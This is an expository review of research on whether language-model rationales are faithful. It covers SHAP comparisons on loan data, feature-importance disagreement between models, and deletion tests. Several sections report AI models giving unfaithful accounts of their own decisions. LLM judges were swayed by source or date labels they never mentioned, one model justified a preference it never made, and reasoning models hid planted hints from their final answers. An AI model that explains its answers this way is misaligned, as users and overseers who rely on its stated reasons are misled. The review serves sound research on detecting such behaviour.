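Such information is easier to get for tables than for text, because a table may have only a few dozen features. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, computed SHAP values for a conventional model and three language models on the same loans. This allows a direct comparison between a reference model's features and those of the language models.

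The dataset contained about 396,000 loans that the lending platform LendingClub issued between 2007 and 2016. Each loan had been either fully paid or charged off (the lender had given up on collecting the debt). Removing five columns, including the issue date and the borrower's address and job title, left 21 predictors. Four-fifths of the loans served as training data and the rest as test data.

The conventional model was LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The language models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They received a loan's details, without any training examples, and had to give the probability that the borrower would repay in full, followed by a brief explanation.

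AlMarri and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen repaid loan than to a randomly chosen unpaid one. Guessing gives 0.5. LightGBM scored 0.73, Gemma 0.67, Llama 0.65 and Qwen 0.61. Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone, so Gemma's differences from LightGBM did not add useful information in this combination.

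The paper describes LightGBM as a transparent and interpretable baseline, which is true only in a loose sense. A person can follow one small decision tree, but the paper's settings allowed up to 10,000 trees with up to 63 leaves each. Early stopping may have kept the number of trees much lower, but identifying the features LightGBM relied on still required SHAP. The reference features are therefore estimates, unlike the weights of a linear classifier.

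The estimates come from 250 test loans. For each loan, the program added the 21 features in only four random orders, because every step requires new answers from the model. This took about 440 calls per loan, or 110,000 per model. The method also combines values from different loans, so it can give a model an impossible application, such as one with grade A and sub-grade F2. Small differences between the estimates are therefore weak evidence.

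### Which loan features mattered

The study reports the importance of ten features. A feature's importance is the average size of its SHAP values, whatever their sign, given here in percentage points of the predicted probability of repayment:

| Feature | LightGBM | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Annual income | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Term | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
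| Interest rate | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Open credit accounts | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Revolving credit utilization | 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Loan amount | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Home ownership | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Grade | 1.3 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

AlMarri and colleagues see a strong overlap in the top features but write that the rankings diverge notably. A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The rank correlation with LightGBM, calculated from this table, is 0.00 for Gemma, 0.04 for Llama and −0.09 for Qwen.

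These figures exaggerate the disagreement, mainly because of grade and sub-grade. Grades run from A to G, and sub-grades such as A1 or G5 divide them further, so anyone who knows the sub-grade also knows the grade. LightGBM relied mostly on sub-grade and the language models mostly on grade, so much of the apparent disagreement is about which of two nearly equivalent columns to use. Adding the two importances and treating them as one feature raises the correlations to 0.38 for Gemma, 0.49 for Llama and 0.55 for Qwen. The sum only approximates the pair's joint importance, and nine features are too few for a precise correlation, but the language models' feature rankings do seem to agree moderately with LightGBM's.

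The choice of rows also affects the result. The rows are ordered by importance to LightGBM, which suggests that AlMarri and colleagues selected LightGBM's top ten. The table leaves out features that none of the models used much, and including them would probably have raised the correlation. It also leaves out loan purpose and verification status, to which Gemma and Llama gave relatively more importance than LightGBM did.

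The table also gives a rough idea of how a completely truthful rationale would score. Suppose each language model named the five listed features that mattered most to it. For Llama these are grade, interest rate, sub-grade, annual income and home ownership. LightGBM's top five are sub-grade, annual income, term, interest rate and debt-to-income ratio, so Llama's coverage would be 3/5. Qwen and Gemma would also score 3/5, whichever feature takes Gemma's tied fifth place. Importances for individual loans would differ from these averages, but the example shows that a rationale can have mediocre coverage and still be exactly right about the language model.

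### Opposite directions for the interest rate

SHAP values also show whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction. A higher interest rate raised the predicted probability of repayment in LightGBM but lowered it in all three language models. Most people would expect it to lower the probability, since lenders charge riskier borrowers more.

AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the language models rely on learned representations that depart from the logic of conventional models. Another possible cause, inferred here and not a finding of the study, is that the interest rate overlaps with sub-grade. If the platform set its rates largely by sub-grade, the rate would add little information to a model that already uses sub-grade. The remaining differences in rate between loans of the same sub-grade may have more to do with the year of the loan than with the borrower. LightGBM could also overstate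 the risk from a poor sub-grade and use the interest rate to correct for it, much as the weights 5, −1 and −1 gave a correct total for "Wall Street". A researcher could test this by retraining LightGBM without grade and sub-grade. If a higher rate then lowered the predicted probability of repayment, the overlap would be the likely cause.

Whatever its cause, the reversal would distort a rationale's score. Suppose that Llama predicts that a borrower will not repay, and its rationale cites the high interest rate. In the reference model, a high rate counts in favour of repayment, so the rationale would appear to cite evidence against the prediction. But judging by Llama's SHAP values, a high rate does push its answer towards default, so the rationale would lose marks for correctly describing Llama.

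### What the models said about debt

AlMarri and colleagues also gave the language models the name of each feature and asked whether it would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all. They compared the SHAP values with the answers for sub-grade and for the debt-to-income ratio, which is the share of a borrower's income that goes to repaying debts.

All three models answered that the debt-to-income ratio has a negative effect on repayment. The SHAP values for Llama and Qwen agreed with this, but for Gemma, high debt-to-income ratios contributed positively to the predicted probability of repayment, contrary to its answer. For sub-grade, the answers and the SHAP values agreed in all three models.

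The Gemma result shows that a language model can describe its use of a feature incorrectly, but it does not show that any particular rationale was false. Gemma was asked about debt-to-income ratios in general, without a specific loan or ratio, and may have answered from general knowledge about lending. A rationale has to explain one decision, and the same statement could have been accurate for a loan with a moderate debt-to-income ratio. The noise in the SHAP estimates also makes a single mismatch less convincing.

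### Agreement between two linear models

The agreement that Patil found between logistic regression and a linear SVM does not rule out suppressors, duplicate words or artifacts. Because both models are linear and learn from the same data, both would tend to use "stock photo" to offset the weight of "stock", split the weight for "Wall Street" among three features, and give weight to the name of the news agency.

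The results for the two models also differ more than the word "robust" suggests. On AG News, Patil's averages give an asymmetry (Δ*) of about 0.15 with logistic regression and about 0.27 with the SVM. The texts and rationales are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the reference model. The asymmetry is also larger with the SVM on the other two data sets.

Any problem with the choice of class would also affect both models. Patil defines supporting features in one passage as those that favour the class the classifier predicts, but elsewhere he refers to the label the language model predicts. This makes no difference when the classifier and the language model agree. But suppose the classifier correctly predicts Business and the language model answers Science/Technology. If the feature lists are based on the classifier's class, "satellite" is a contradicting feature, and a rationale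 that cites it in support of Science/Technology gets high contradiction coverage and low support coverage. The asymmetry would then partly measure how often the language model disagrees with the classifier.

### How much the lists vary between kinds of model

A more demanding test would use reference models that work in different ways. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, compared the most important words in two linear SVMs with different penalties, in XGBoost, which sums decision trees as LightGBM does, and in two neural networks, one of which was BERT, an early language model. The tasks were to classify Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, classify sentences from film reviews, and tell genuine reviews from ones people wrote to deceive.

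They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both. For one Yelp review, they print the ten most important words by each model's own measure, such as the SVM's weights. The SVM and XGBoost lists share six words, including "fresh", "quick" and "favorite", for a similarity of 6/14, or 0.43. The SVM and BERT lists share only "quick", for a similarity of 1/19, or 0.05. A rationale that accurately named BERT's ten words would therefore include only one of the SVM's ten, a coverage of 0.1.

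The same pattern appeared in their averages. The two SVMs had the most similar lists, which is another reason not to make much of agreement between two linear classifiers. The SVM and XGBoost lists were more like each other than like those of the neural networks. Comparing only the strongest few words did not reliably increase the overlap. For the film-review sentences, XGBoost and one of the neural networks overlapped less on their top one or two words than random lists would.

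Part of the difference comes from how one measures importance. BERT's built-in measure was attention, the weight the network gives each word when it combines information, but researchers disagree about whether attention explains a model's output. Lai and colleagues therefore also used LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a complex model's behaviour around one input. With LIME, the SVM and BERT lists for the same review share three words instead of one, so the similarity rises to 3/17, or 0.18. Even for the SVM alone, the list from its weights and the list from LIME share only five of ten words.

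Lai and colleagues also tested whether models that give the same answer do so for similar reasons. They compared the overlap between two models' lists when the models agreed about a text's label and when they disagreed. Overlap was generally higher when the models agreed about the film-review sentences, but not about deceptive reviews, where agreement sometimes went with less similar lists. Overlap was also usually lower for longer texts, which makes film reviews a harder case for the check than short news items.

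Lai and colleagues' figures can't be applied directly to DeepSeek-R1, because BERT is far smaller and older and they trained it on each task, whereas a language model that answers from a prompt was trained on other data. Their results still show that models trained on the same data could give the same label and differ in which words were important.

### Equally accurate models

Many different models often have nearly the same accuracy. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A researcher therefore often can't resolve disagreement between reference models by choosing the most accurate one and trusting its list.

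*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) uses 10,000 simulated credit scores as an example, for which the correct importances are known. The formula for the score is linear, and its four features are independent of each other. A feature's importance is the average size of its SHAP values, which here equals its weight multiplied by a quarter of its range. Each credit inquiry lowers the score by 15 points, and the number of inquiries ranges from 0 to 10, so the importance of inquiries is 15 × 10/4 = 37.5. The importance is 31.25 for the length of the credit history, 25 for the share of available credit in use and 24 for late payments.

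Li trained five models on these data. All had low error, but their SHAP values differed. The importance of credit history ranged from 27.7 in an SVM to 35.4 in one of the neural networks. Li stresses that even the order of the features can change, but only credit use and late payments switched places, and their correct values are almost equal. In this simple case, all five models ranked inquiries first and credit history second.

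Text leaves much more room for disagreement because it has thousands of features, many of which overlap. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also used simulated data with a linear formula, and found that SHAP and LIME often failed to recover even the direction of a feature's true effect and did worse as the number of features grew. This is partly because SHAP measures each value against the average, so a short credit history gets a negative SHAP value even though each additional year raises the score. Dividing the SHAP value by the distance from the average brought the results closer to the true effects but did not remove the problem.

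Researchers sometimes treat explanations of a model as explanations of its data. Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42 per cent used the results to draw conclusions about the data instead of the model. Li goes further and defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects the true relationships in the data. High coverage of an accurate reference model's features would be direct evidence of faithfulness under that definition, but not if faithfulness means accurately reporting what led the language model to its answer.

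Using several accurate reference models of different kinds is a partial remedy. Ragodos and colleagues found that averaging explanations over a family of accurate models brought the explanations closer to the true effects but did not fully correct them. For rationales, a researcher could keep only the words that are important in most of the reference models, or report the range of coverage scores across them. This would reduce the influence of arbitrary choices, such as how a model divides the weight for "Wall Street". It would not remove the news agency's name, because any accurate model trained on the archive is likely to learn it.

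## Whether a post-hoc narrative could earn the same score

Patil concludes from the asymmetry that rationales are systematically related to the predictive evidence in a text and are not "purely unconstrained" narrative. A language model that wrote its reasons without regard to the text could mention many predictive words or few, depending on how much it wrote, but it would have no way to mention more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones just when its answer was correct. The two kinds of coverage did move in opposite directions on the three main data sets, so the rationales must be connected with the texts in some way.

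The connection need not be the one that faithfulness requires. For example, two models might classify news items and explain their labels. The first, a reporter, chooses a label because of certain words in the text and then cites those words. The second, a narrator, chooses a label for a reason it never mentions, such as having memorized the item during training, and then cites words from the text that suit the label. Both models' rationales follow the text, but only the reporter's are faithful. Whether the asymmetry can distinguish the two models depends partly on which words count as supporting.

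### Three definitions of a supporting feature

Patil switches between two standards, the language model's label and the classifier's class. In his discussion and conclusion, he uses a third, describing the contradicting words in rationales for wrong answers as opposing the true label.

The choice matters when the language model is wrong. Suppose the editors and the classifier both file the headline "Chip maker's shares fall after satellite launch delay" under Business, but the language model files it under Science/Technology and gives the reason that "the item is about a satellite launch".

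| Supporting words favour | Label | Support coverage | Contradiction coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's label | Science/Technology | 2/3 | 0/4 |
| The classifier's class | Business | 0/4 | 2/3 |
| The true label | Business | 0/4 | 2/3 |

The same rationale gets opposite scores. The only formula Patil gives for a word's contribution uses the classifier's class, so his program probably used it too. But a narrator can produce an asymmetry under any of the three definitions.

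### A narrator scored by the classifier's class

Suppose a text has five words for Business and five for Science/Technology, and the classifier correctly predicts Business. The narrator always mentions three of the five words for its own label and one of the five for the other.

If it answers Business, its support coverage is 3/5 = 0.6 and its contradiction coverage is 1/5 = 0.2. If it answers Science/Technology, the three words that suit its label are on the contradicting list, so its support coverage is 0.2 and its contradiction coverage is 0.6. Over many such texts:

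Δsupport = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

Δcontra = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

Δ* = 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8

The narrator's score of 0.8 is more than twice the largest asymmetry in Patil's results, even though the narrator could have chosen every label by tossing a coin. A reporter that mentioned words at the same rates would also score 0.8. Using the true label to define supporting features would give the same result, without requiring the classifier to be correct.

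A real classifier sometimes makes the same mistake as the language model. The supporting words then favour the narrator's label, and the narrator scores 0.6 and 0.2 despite being wrong. Its asymmetry therefore depends on how often the classifier disagrees with it:

Δ* = 0.8 × (share of wrong answers with disagreement − share of correct answers with disagreement)

The same reasoning applies to Patil's averages. On AG News, with the SVM as the reference model, rationales for correct answers covered 0.542 of the supporting words and 0.157 of the contradicting words. Suppose a narrator always mentions the words for and against its own label at these rates, and the SVM disagrees with 35 per cent of the narrator's wrong answers and none of its correct ones. For wrong answers, the narrator would average 0.407 for supporting words and 0.292 for contradicting words, close to the 0.413 and 0.294 that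 Patil reports. For the IMDB film reviews, assuming disagreement on 55 per cent of wrong answers reproduces both reported averages to within 0.001.

Disagreement on 35 per cent of the wrong answers is plausible for AG News, because the accuracy of comparable linear classifiers implies at least about a third. With logistic regression, disagreement on 20 per cent would be enough, so this narrator would probably have produced a larger asymmetry than Patil measured. The fit is worse on WikiOntology, where rationales for wrong answers mention fewer words from the two lists combined. These comparisons mean that the averages for news items and reviews could arise even if DeepSeek-R1 explains its correct and wrong answers in the same way. They are not evidence that it is a narrator, since a reporter with the same habits would fit equally well.

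### A narrator scored by its own label

If supporting words are defined as those that favour the language model's own label, disagreement with the classifier no longer affects the scores. A narrator that always mentioned three of the five words for its label and one of the five against it would score 0.6 and 0.2 whether its label was right or wrong, so Δ* would be zero.

The asymmetry returns if the narrator tends to mention the words that stand out. Suppose it mentions each strong word with probability 0.6 and each weak word with probability 0.2, whichever label the word favours. Most of the strong words in a text usually favour the correct label, which is why a linear classifier can identify that label. When the narrator is right, four strong words and one weak word might favour its label, while one strong word and four weak words favour the other. When it is wrong, these numbers are reversed.

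| Narrator's answer | Expected support coverage | Expected contradiction coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2)/5 = 0.52 | (1 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.2)/5 = 0.28 |
| Wrong | (1 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.2)/5 = 0.28 | (4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2)/5 = 0.52 |

Δ* is (0.52 − 0.28) − (0.28 − 0.52) = 0.48. This narrator gets that score just by summarising the conspicuous parts of the text, which most rationales do to some extent. It doesn't select words to suit its label.

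Patil's result therefore rules out narratives unrelated to the text, but not narratives built from it. This is a modest conclusion, because we would expect a capable language model to mention what a news item is about when explaining its label. To distinguish a rationale that reports what produced the answer from a post-hoc narrative, researchers need evidence about whether the cited words affected the answer. They can look for it by changing the input, for example with deletion tests.

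### Predictive words from general knowledge

A rationale can also match the reference features when it depends on the text only through the label. For example, a narrator could use one fixed sentence for each label, such as "the item concerns companies, shares and markets" for Business and "the item concerns satellites, launches and research" for Science/Technology. For the headline, the Business sentence matches "shares" and the Science/Technology sentence matches "satellite" and "launch", because the second version of Patil's check reduces words to their dictionary forms before comparing them. If supporting words favour the classifier's class, this narrator can also produce a positive asymmetry, because its sentence for a wrong label matches words on the contradicting list.

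Language models have knowledge of this kind. Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, gave models the names of the features in a data set and a description of what to predict, but none of the data. In one method, the model rated each feature's importance between 0 and 1, for example the importance of blood pressure for predicting heart failure. The researchers trained an ordinary prediction model on the features with the highest ratings. The features that GPT-4 selected worked about as well as those selected by LASSO, a linear model that is fitted to the training data and sets many weights to zero.

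Jeong and colleagues also found that the ratings correlated with standard measures of importance, including SHAP values, and generally more strongly for larger models. A model that can name important features without seeing a case can also name them in its rationale for a case it decided on other grounds.

More recent results suggest that this ability has limits. *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (Memar, Wang and Agah, 2026) tested it on six data sets. On the three classification tasks, prediction models trained on features selected by the small model Qwen2.5-7B had an average ROC-AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.878 for the larger Llama-3.3-70B and 0.889 to 0.910 for four statistical methods. Part of the small model's disadvantage may come from keeping fewer features, an average of 30 per cent compared with 38 to 67 per cent for the statistical methods.

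Memar and colleagues also measured how much the feature names contributed by replacing them with meaningless ones while keeping the number of selected features the same. On tasks with a numerical outcome, the real names raised R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the prediction model explains, by 0.196. On classification tasks, they raised ROC-AUC by only 0.016. In this experiment, Qwen also received summary statistics for each feature but not the name of the outcome, so it had little opportunity to use prior knowledge about the task.

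Both studies used tabular data, so they don't measure how well a model can guess the predictive words in news or film reviews. Guessing those words is probably easier than guessing the predictive columns of a table, since anyone who knows what business news is would expect it to contain "shares". A researcher could measure how much overlap comes from guessing by giving a second model only the label, asking it for a typical rationale, and scoring the result against the same lists.

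A rationale can contain enough evidence to lead other models to the same answer without showing how the first model reached it. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models the same written reasoning about medical calculations, after removing explicit statements of the answer. Agreement between the models rose from 25 to 66 per cent, and some of the added agreement was on wrong answers. The text evidently contained content that other models could use, but a post-hoc narrative could contain such content too.

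### Source and date labels that judges did not mention

Real language models sometimes behave like these imaginary narrators. Researchers test for this by adding irrelevant hints, called planted cues, to an input and checking whether the answer changes and whether the rationale mentions the cue. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin, Michael and colleagues added biasing features to prompts. In some prompts, for instance, the positions of the correct answers in the worked examples followed a pattern. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention the cues.

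*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applied the method to language models that judge other texts. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash each compared 100 pairs of answers to questions from ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The models had to choose the better text and then give a brief reason, so the explanation came after the label, as it may have in Patil's experiment.

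The researchers labelled each text with a sentence about its source or date, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)". The source was a human author, a human expert, a language model or unknown, and the date was 2025 or 1950. They then swapped the two labels without changing the texts or their order. A judge whose choices depended only on the quality of the texts would choose the first text equally often in both conditions.

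| Judge and texts | Labels swapped | First text chosen with the first label | First text chosen with the second label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 2025 / 1950 | 72% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, answers | expert / unknown | 62% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, stories | 2025 / 1950 | 77% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, stories | human / language model | 78% | 62% |
| Gemini, answers | 2025 / 1950 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini, stories | 2025 / 1950 | 77% | 73% |
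| Gemini, stories | human / language model | 83% | 61% |

Marioriyad and colleagues describe their measure as the proportion of verdicts that flipped, but they calculate it as the difference between the two percentages. The true proportion could be higher, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. In the test using dates on the answers, at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts must have flipped.

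The study reports no confidence intervals, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 points. Even if all 100 verdicts had changed, 65 would have had to favour the newer label and 35 the older one, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 200 experiments. The difference of four points for Gemini and the dates on the stories could easily be due to chance.

Marioriyad and colleagues report that none of the roughly 3,400 justifications mentioned a label. The judges instead praised qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. The study covered 34 combinations of judge, texts and labels, with 100 comparisons each. The researchers do not explain how they checked the justifications, and in their abstract they claim only that mentions of labels were almost absent.

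The instructions may also have led the judges to leave the labels out of their justifications. For the question-answering pairs, the prompt told the judges to consider correctness and clarity, so a judge that gave its reasons in those terms was following instructions. That does not make the justifications faithful. When swapping two labels reverses a verdict, a justification that cites only the quality of the text omits a factor that affected the verdict.

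### Explanations that change when the verdict does not

In *The Silent Judge*, a label changed the verdict and the reason then supported the new verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, also examined cases where the verdict stayed the same. They had five small models compare two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither was much better than the other. The five models saw the summaries with no labels, with true or false labels for the type of system that wrote them, or with impressive-looking badges that meant nothing.

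The explanations changed even when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations written with and without labels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). Under the paper's formula, 0.75 means that the two explanations' numerical representations point in largely opposite directions, which is implausible for two comments on the same summaries. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a threshold, which the paper also defines.

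The effect was clearer when judges first saw false labels and then learned the true ones. With the ordinary prompt, they changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 per cent of cases, although the summaries had not changed. Requiring them to quote evidence before scoring reduced this to between 5 and 22 per cent. The correction itself may have encouraged the judges to reconsider, so these figures probably overstate the effect of the labels alone.

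The evidence on verdicts is mixed. When the researchers added true labels, all the measured movement in the ordinary judges' verdicts was towards the outcome the labels favoured. With false labels, there was almost no movement towards the outcome they favoured. A simple preference for one type of author would have produced such movement in both conditions. The measure gives the direction of movement but not its size, and the paper has no confidence intervals. The study is therefore better evidence that explanations are sensitive to irrelevant labels than that labels consistently control verdicts.

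In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested more directly whether a language model can write reasons for a choice it never made. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of responses from an AI assistant. After a model chose one response, it received a calm message thanking it for choosing the other and asking what made that one stronger.

In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 objected in 99 of 100 cases when told it had preferred the response it had rejected. In an example where it did not object, it had first chosen Response B and called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it wrote that A was focused and clear and that B introduced a confusing tangent. Both justifications described the texts, but the second cannot be the model's reason for choosing A, because it had chosen B.

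DeepSeek-R1, the model in Patil's study, accepted the false statement in 1.5 per cent of cases when its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, and in 51.7 per cent when it had given only a label. Wu concludes that models often detect the swap by comparing it with their own earlier text rather than by monitoring their preferences.

The result does not apply to all models, since six of the fifteen almost always noticed the swap whether or not they had given reasons. Those that accepted it may have been going along with the user rather than mistaken about their choice, because their original label was still visible. Either way, DeepSeek-R1 seems able to argue for a label it did not choose.

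### Hints that reasoning models admit

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and it sometimes does disclose what influenced the answer. Young gave twelve such models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. He counted a hint as influential when the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. A separate language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

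Of 10,276 influenced answers, 69.7 per cent had reasoning that acknowledged the hint. The rate varied with the kind of hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

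The sixth hint moved the suggested answer to the first position and added no text. It had little influence, and Young left it out of these figures.

The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, much higher than the 39 per cent Young cites from an earlier test. That test, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, also found a rate of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young suggests that his rate for DeepSeek-R1 was higher because his hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and he defined acknowledgment more broadly. Both results could be accurate for the hints tested, so neither gives a general rate of faithfulness.

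Young also describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logical puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. How often a model acknowledges one kind of influence is therefore a poor guide to whether it will acknowledge another.

In Young's study, the share of professor hints counted as acknowledged depended on how acknowledgment was defined. A procedure that first searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor believes" counted 97.3 per cent, while a language model that judged whether the reasoning actually depended on the hint counted only 53.9 per cent. The reasoning can mention a professor's opinion and then present the answer as independently reached. Coverage has a similar problem, because a rationale can mention a reference feature that had no effect on the label.

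Admissions were also less common in the text a user would normally read. A keyword search found references to the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. The figures were 95.5 and 72.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and 93.0 and 0.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select an answer, not explain it, so some final answers may have been too short to contain any reasons. When checking rationales, it matters which text a researcher scores, because a chain of thought and a short final explanation of the same answer could differ in faithfulness.

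Planted cues are artificial, so these experiments do not show how often unmentioned influences affect ordinary classification. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which did not use planted cues, gives them some support. It examined 15 leading models and one model that had only been pretrained. In one example, a model answered No to two related questions and switched its argument to justify each answer. The researchers considered whether models might sometimes recall different facts for different questions, but thought that several lines of evidence pointed to rationalization instead.

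### Why a list of words misses these influences

Suppose that a researcher adds the sentence "A senior editor has already filed this item under Science/Technology" to the request about the headline, and that the language model changes its answer from Business to Science/Technology. The score then depends on what the model writes. The coverage figures here use the definition in which supporting words favour the language model's own label:

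| Rationale | Report of the influence | Support coverage | Contradiction coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The item is about a satellite launch." | Omitted | 2/3 | 0/4 |
| "I followed the senior editor's decision." | Admitted | 0/3 | 0/4 |

The misleading rationale has the higher support coverage. If supporting words are instead defined as those that favour the classifier's class, the misleading rationale's score becomes 0/4 and 2/3, but only because the new label is wrong. Admitting the influence of the editor's decision would not raise the score under either definition, because that decision is on neither list.

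Adding the cue to the reference model's features would not solve the problem. A planted cue is irrelevant to the correct label by design, so a classifier trained on correct labels should give it little weight. A more accurate reference model would be even less likely to list it. Some influences on the language model, such as the order of two answers or its memory of a test item, aren't words, so a classifier that adds up word values has no feature for them.

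The asymmetry over many texts is no better as a warning sign. If hidden cues push a language model towards wrong labels and it cites words that suit those labels, the classifier will often disagree with the language model's wrong answers. That disagreement makes Δ* large, by the calculation for the first narrator. A reference model would have to learn from the language model's own answers, to requests with and without the editor's sentence, to give that sentence a weight.

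## Changing the input to see what the language model depends on

If someone removed the words that the reporter and the narrator from the previous section had each cited, the reporter's answer would change or become less certain, but the narrator's would not. Researchers can use such edits to learn what a language model relies on, without needing a reference model.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes part of the input and measures how the model's answer changes. The two standard measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2020), a collection of data sets in which people marked the words that justify each label. Both use the probability p that the model gives to its original answer:

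comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the cited words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(cited words alone)

If the cited words matter, removing them lowers the probability of the model's answer a lot, so a faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness. It should also have a sufficiency score close to zero, because sufficiency measures how much the probability drops when only the cited words are kept, and it barely drops if those words are enough to produce the answer.

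Suppose, as before, that the language model labels the headline "Chip maker's shares fall after satellite launch delay" as Business mainly because of "Chip maker's". With invented probabilities, the two measures could look like this:

| Cited words | Full text | Without them | Them alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shares, fall | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
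| Chip maker's | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The rationale about the falling share price does badly on both measures, despite its plausibility.

Comprehensiveness can also miss words that the model uses. If "Chip maker's" and "shares" were each enough to produce the answer, deleting only one would change little, and both would look unimportant. So although a large drop is fairly good evidence that the deleted words mattered, a small drop is weak evidence that they did not, especially in a long text that repeats the same information in different words.

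### Texts unlike anything the model has seen

Keeping only "Chip maker's" leaves a fragment that no news archive would contain. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raised a general objection to such inputs in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. A model trained on whole texts has not learned how to treat cut-up ones, so its answers to them depend partly on accidents of training, such as its random initial weights. A drop in probability then reflects both the lost information and the unfamiliar input.

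One remedy is to include cut-up texts in training, so that the model is tested on a kind of text it was trained on. A researcher can do this with a small classifier, but not with a language model that a company provides over the internet. Retraining also produces a different model from the one that wrote the rationale.

A second reply, which takes less work, is to delete the same number of words at random and compare the effects. Random deletions make a text about as strange, so any additional effect of deleting the cited words probably comes from their content. The comparison is imperfect because deleting a verb damages a sentence more than deleting an adjective. A third reply is to replace words instead of deleting them, so that the text still reads naturally.

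None of these replies has settled the matter. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) calls it a widely discussed but unsolved question, and shows that deletion tests also fail when a model's answers don't depend on the text. The researchers asked language models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Before additional training, Llama-2 answered that it follows in more than 80 per cent of cases. Masking every word of the input never changed its answer, so even a perfect list of its reasons would have scored zero.

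### Removing the reference features from news items

Patil ran a deletion test of his own, which the previous sections left aside. For each AG News item, he removed the strongest supporting features, the strongest contradicting features or a random set of features, and had the language model classify what was left. The last two columns compare each answer with the answer to the same item after random removal:

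| Features removed | Accuracy | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.37% | – | – |
| Supporting | 84.75% | 276 | 230 |
| Contradicting | 87.68% | 98 | 270 |

Patil concludes that the reference features are behaviourally meaningful to the language model. A paired test shows how far the counts support this. Items that are correct in both conditions, or wrong in both, do not help to tell the conditions apart, so the test uses only the b items that changed in one direction and the c items that changed in the other:

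χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two kinds of removal had the same effect on accuracy, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time. It is 46²/506, or about 4.2, for the supporting features, which is just above 3.84. For the contradicting features it is 172²/368, or about 80, which is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

The effect of the supporting features is also small. The model gave 46 fewer correct answers out of 7,458, or 0.6 percentage points, when they were removed than when random features were removed. Accuracy on the intact items was 84.7 per cent, and removing the supporting features did not lower it. Removing random features raised accuracy by 0.7 points, which suggests that the runs differed in some other way, perhaps in the wording of the request.

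Patil adds that about 7.3 per cent of answers differed between removal of supporting features and random removal. Most of these changes cancel out, and some borderline items would probably change after any edit. Comparing two random removals would have shown how many.

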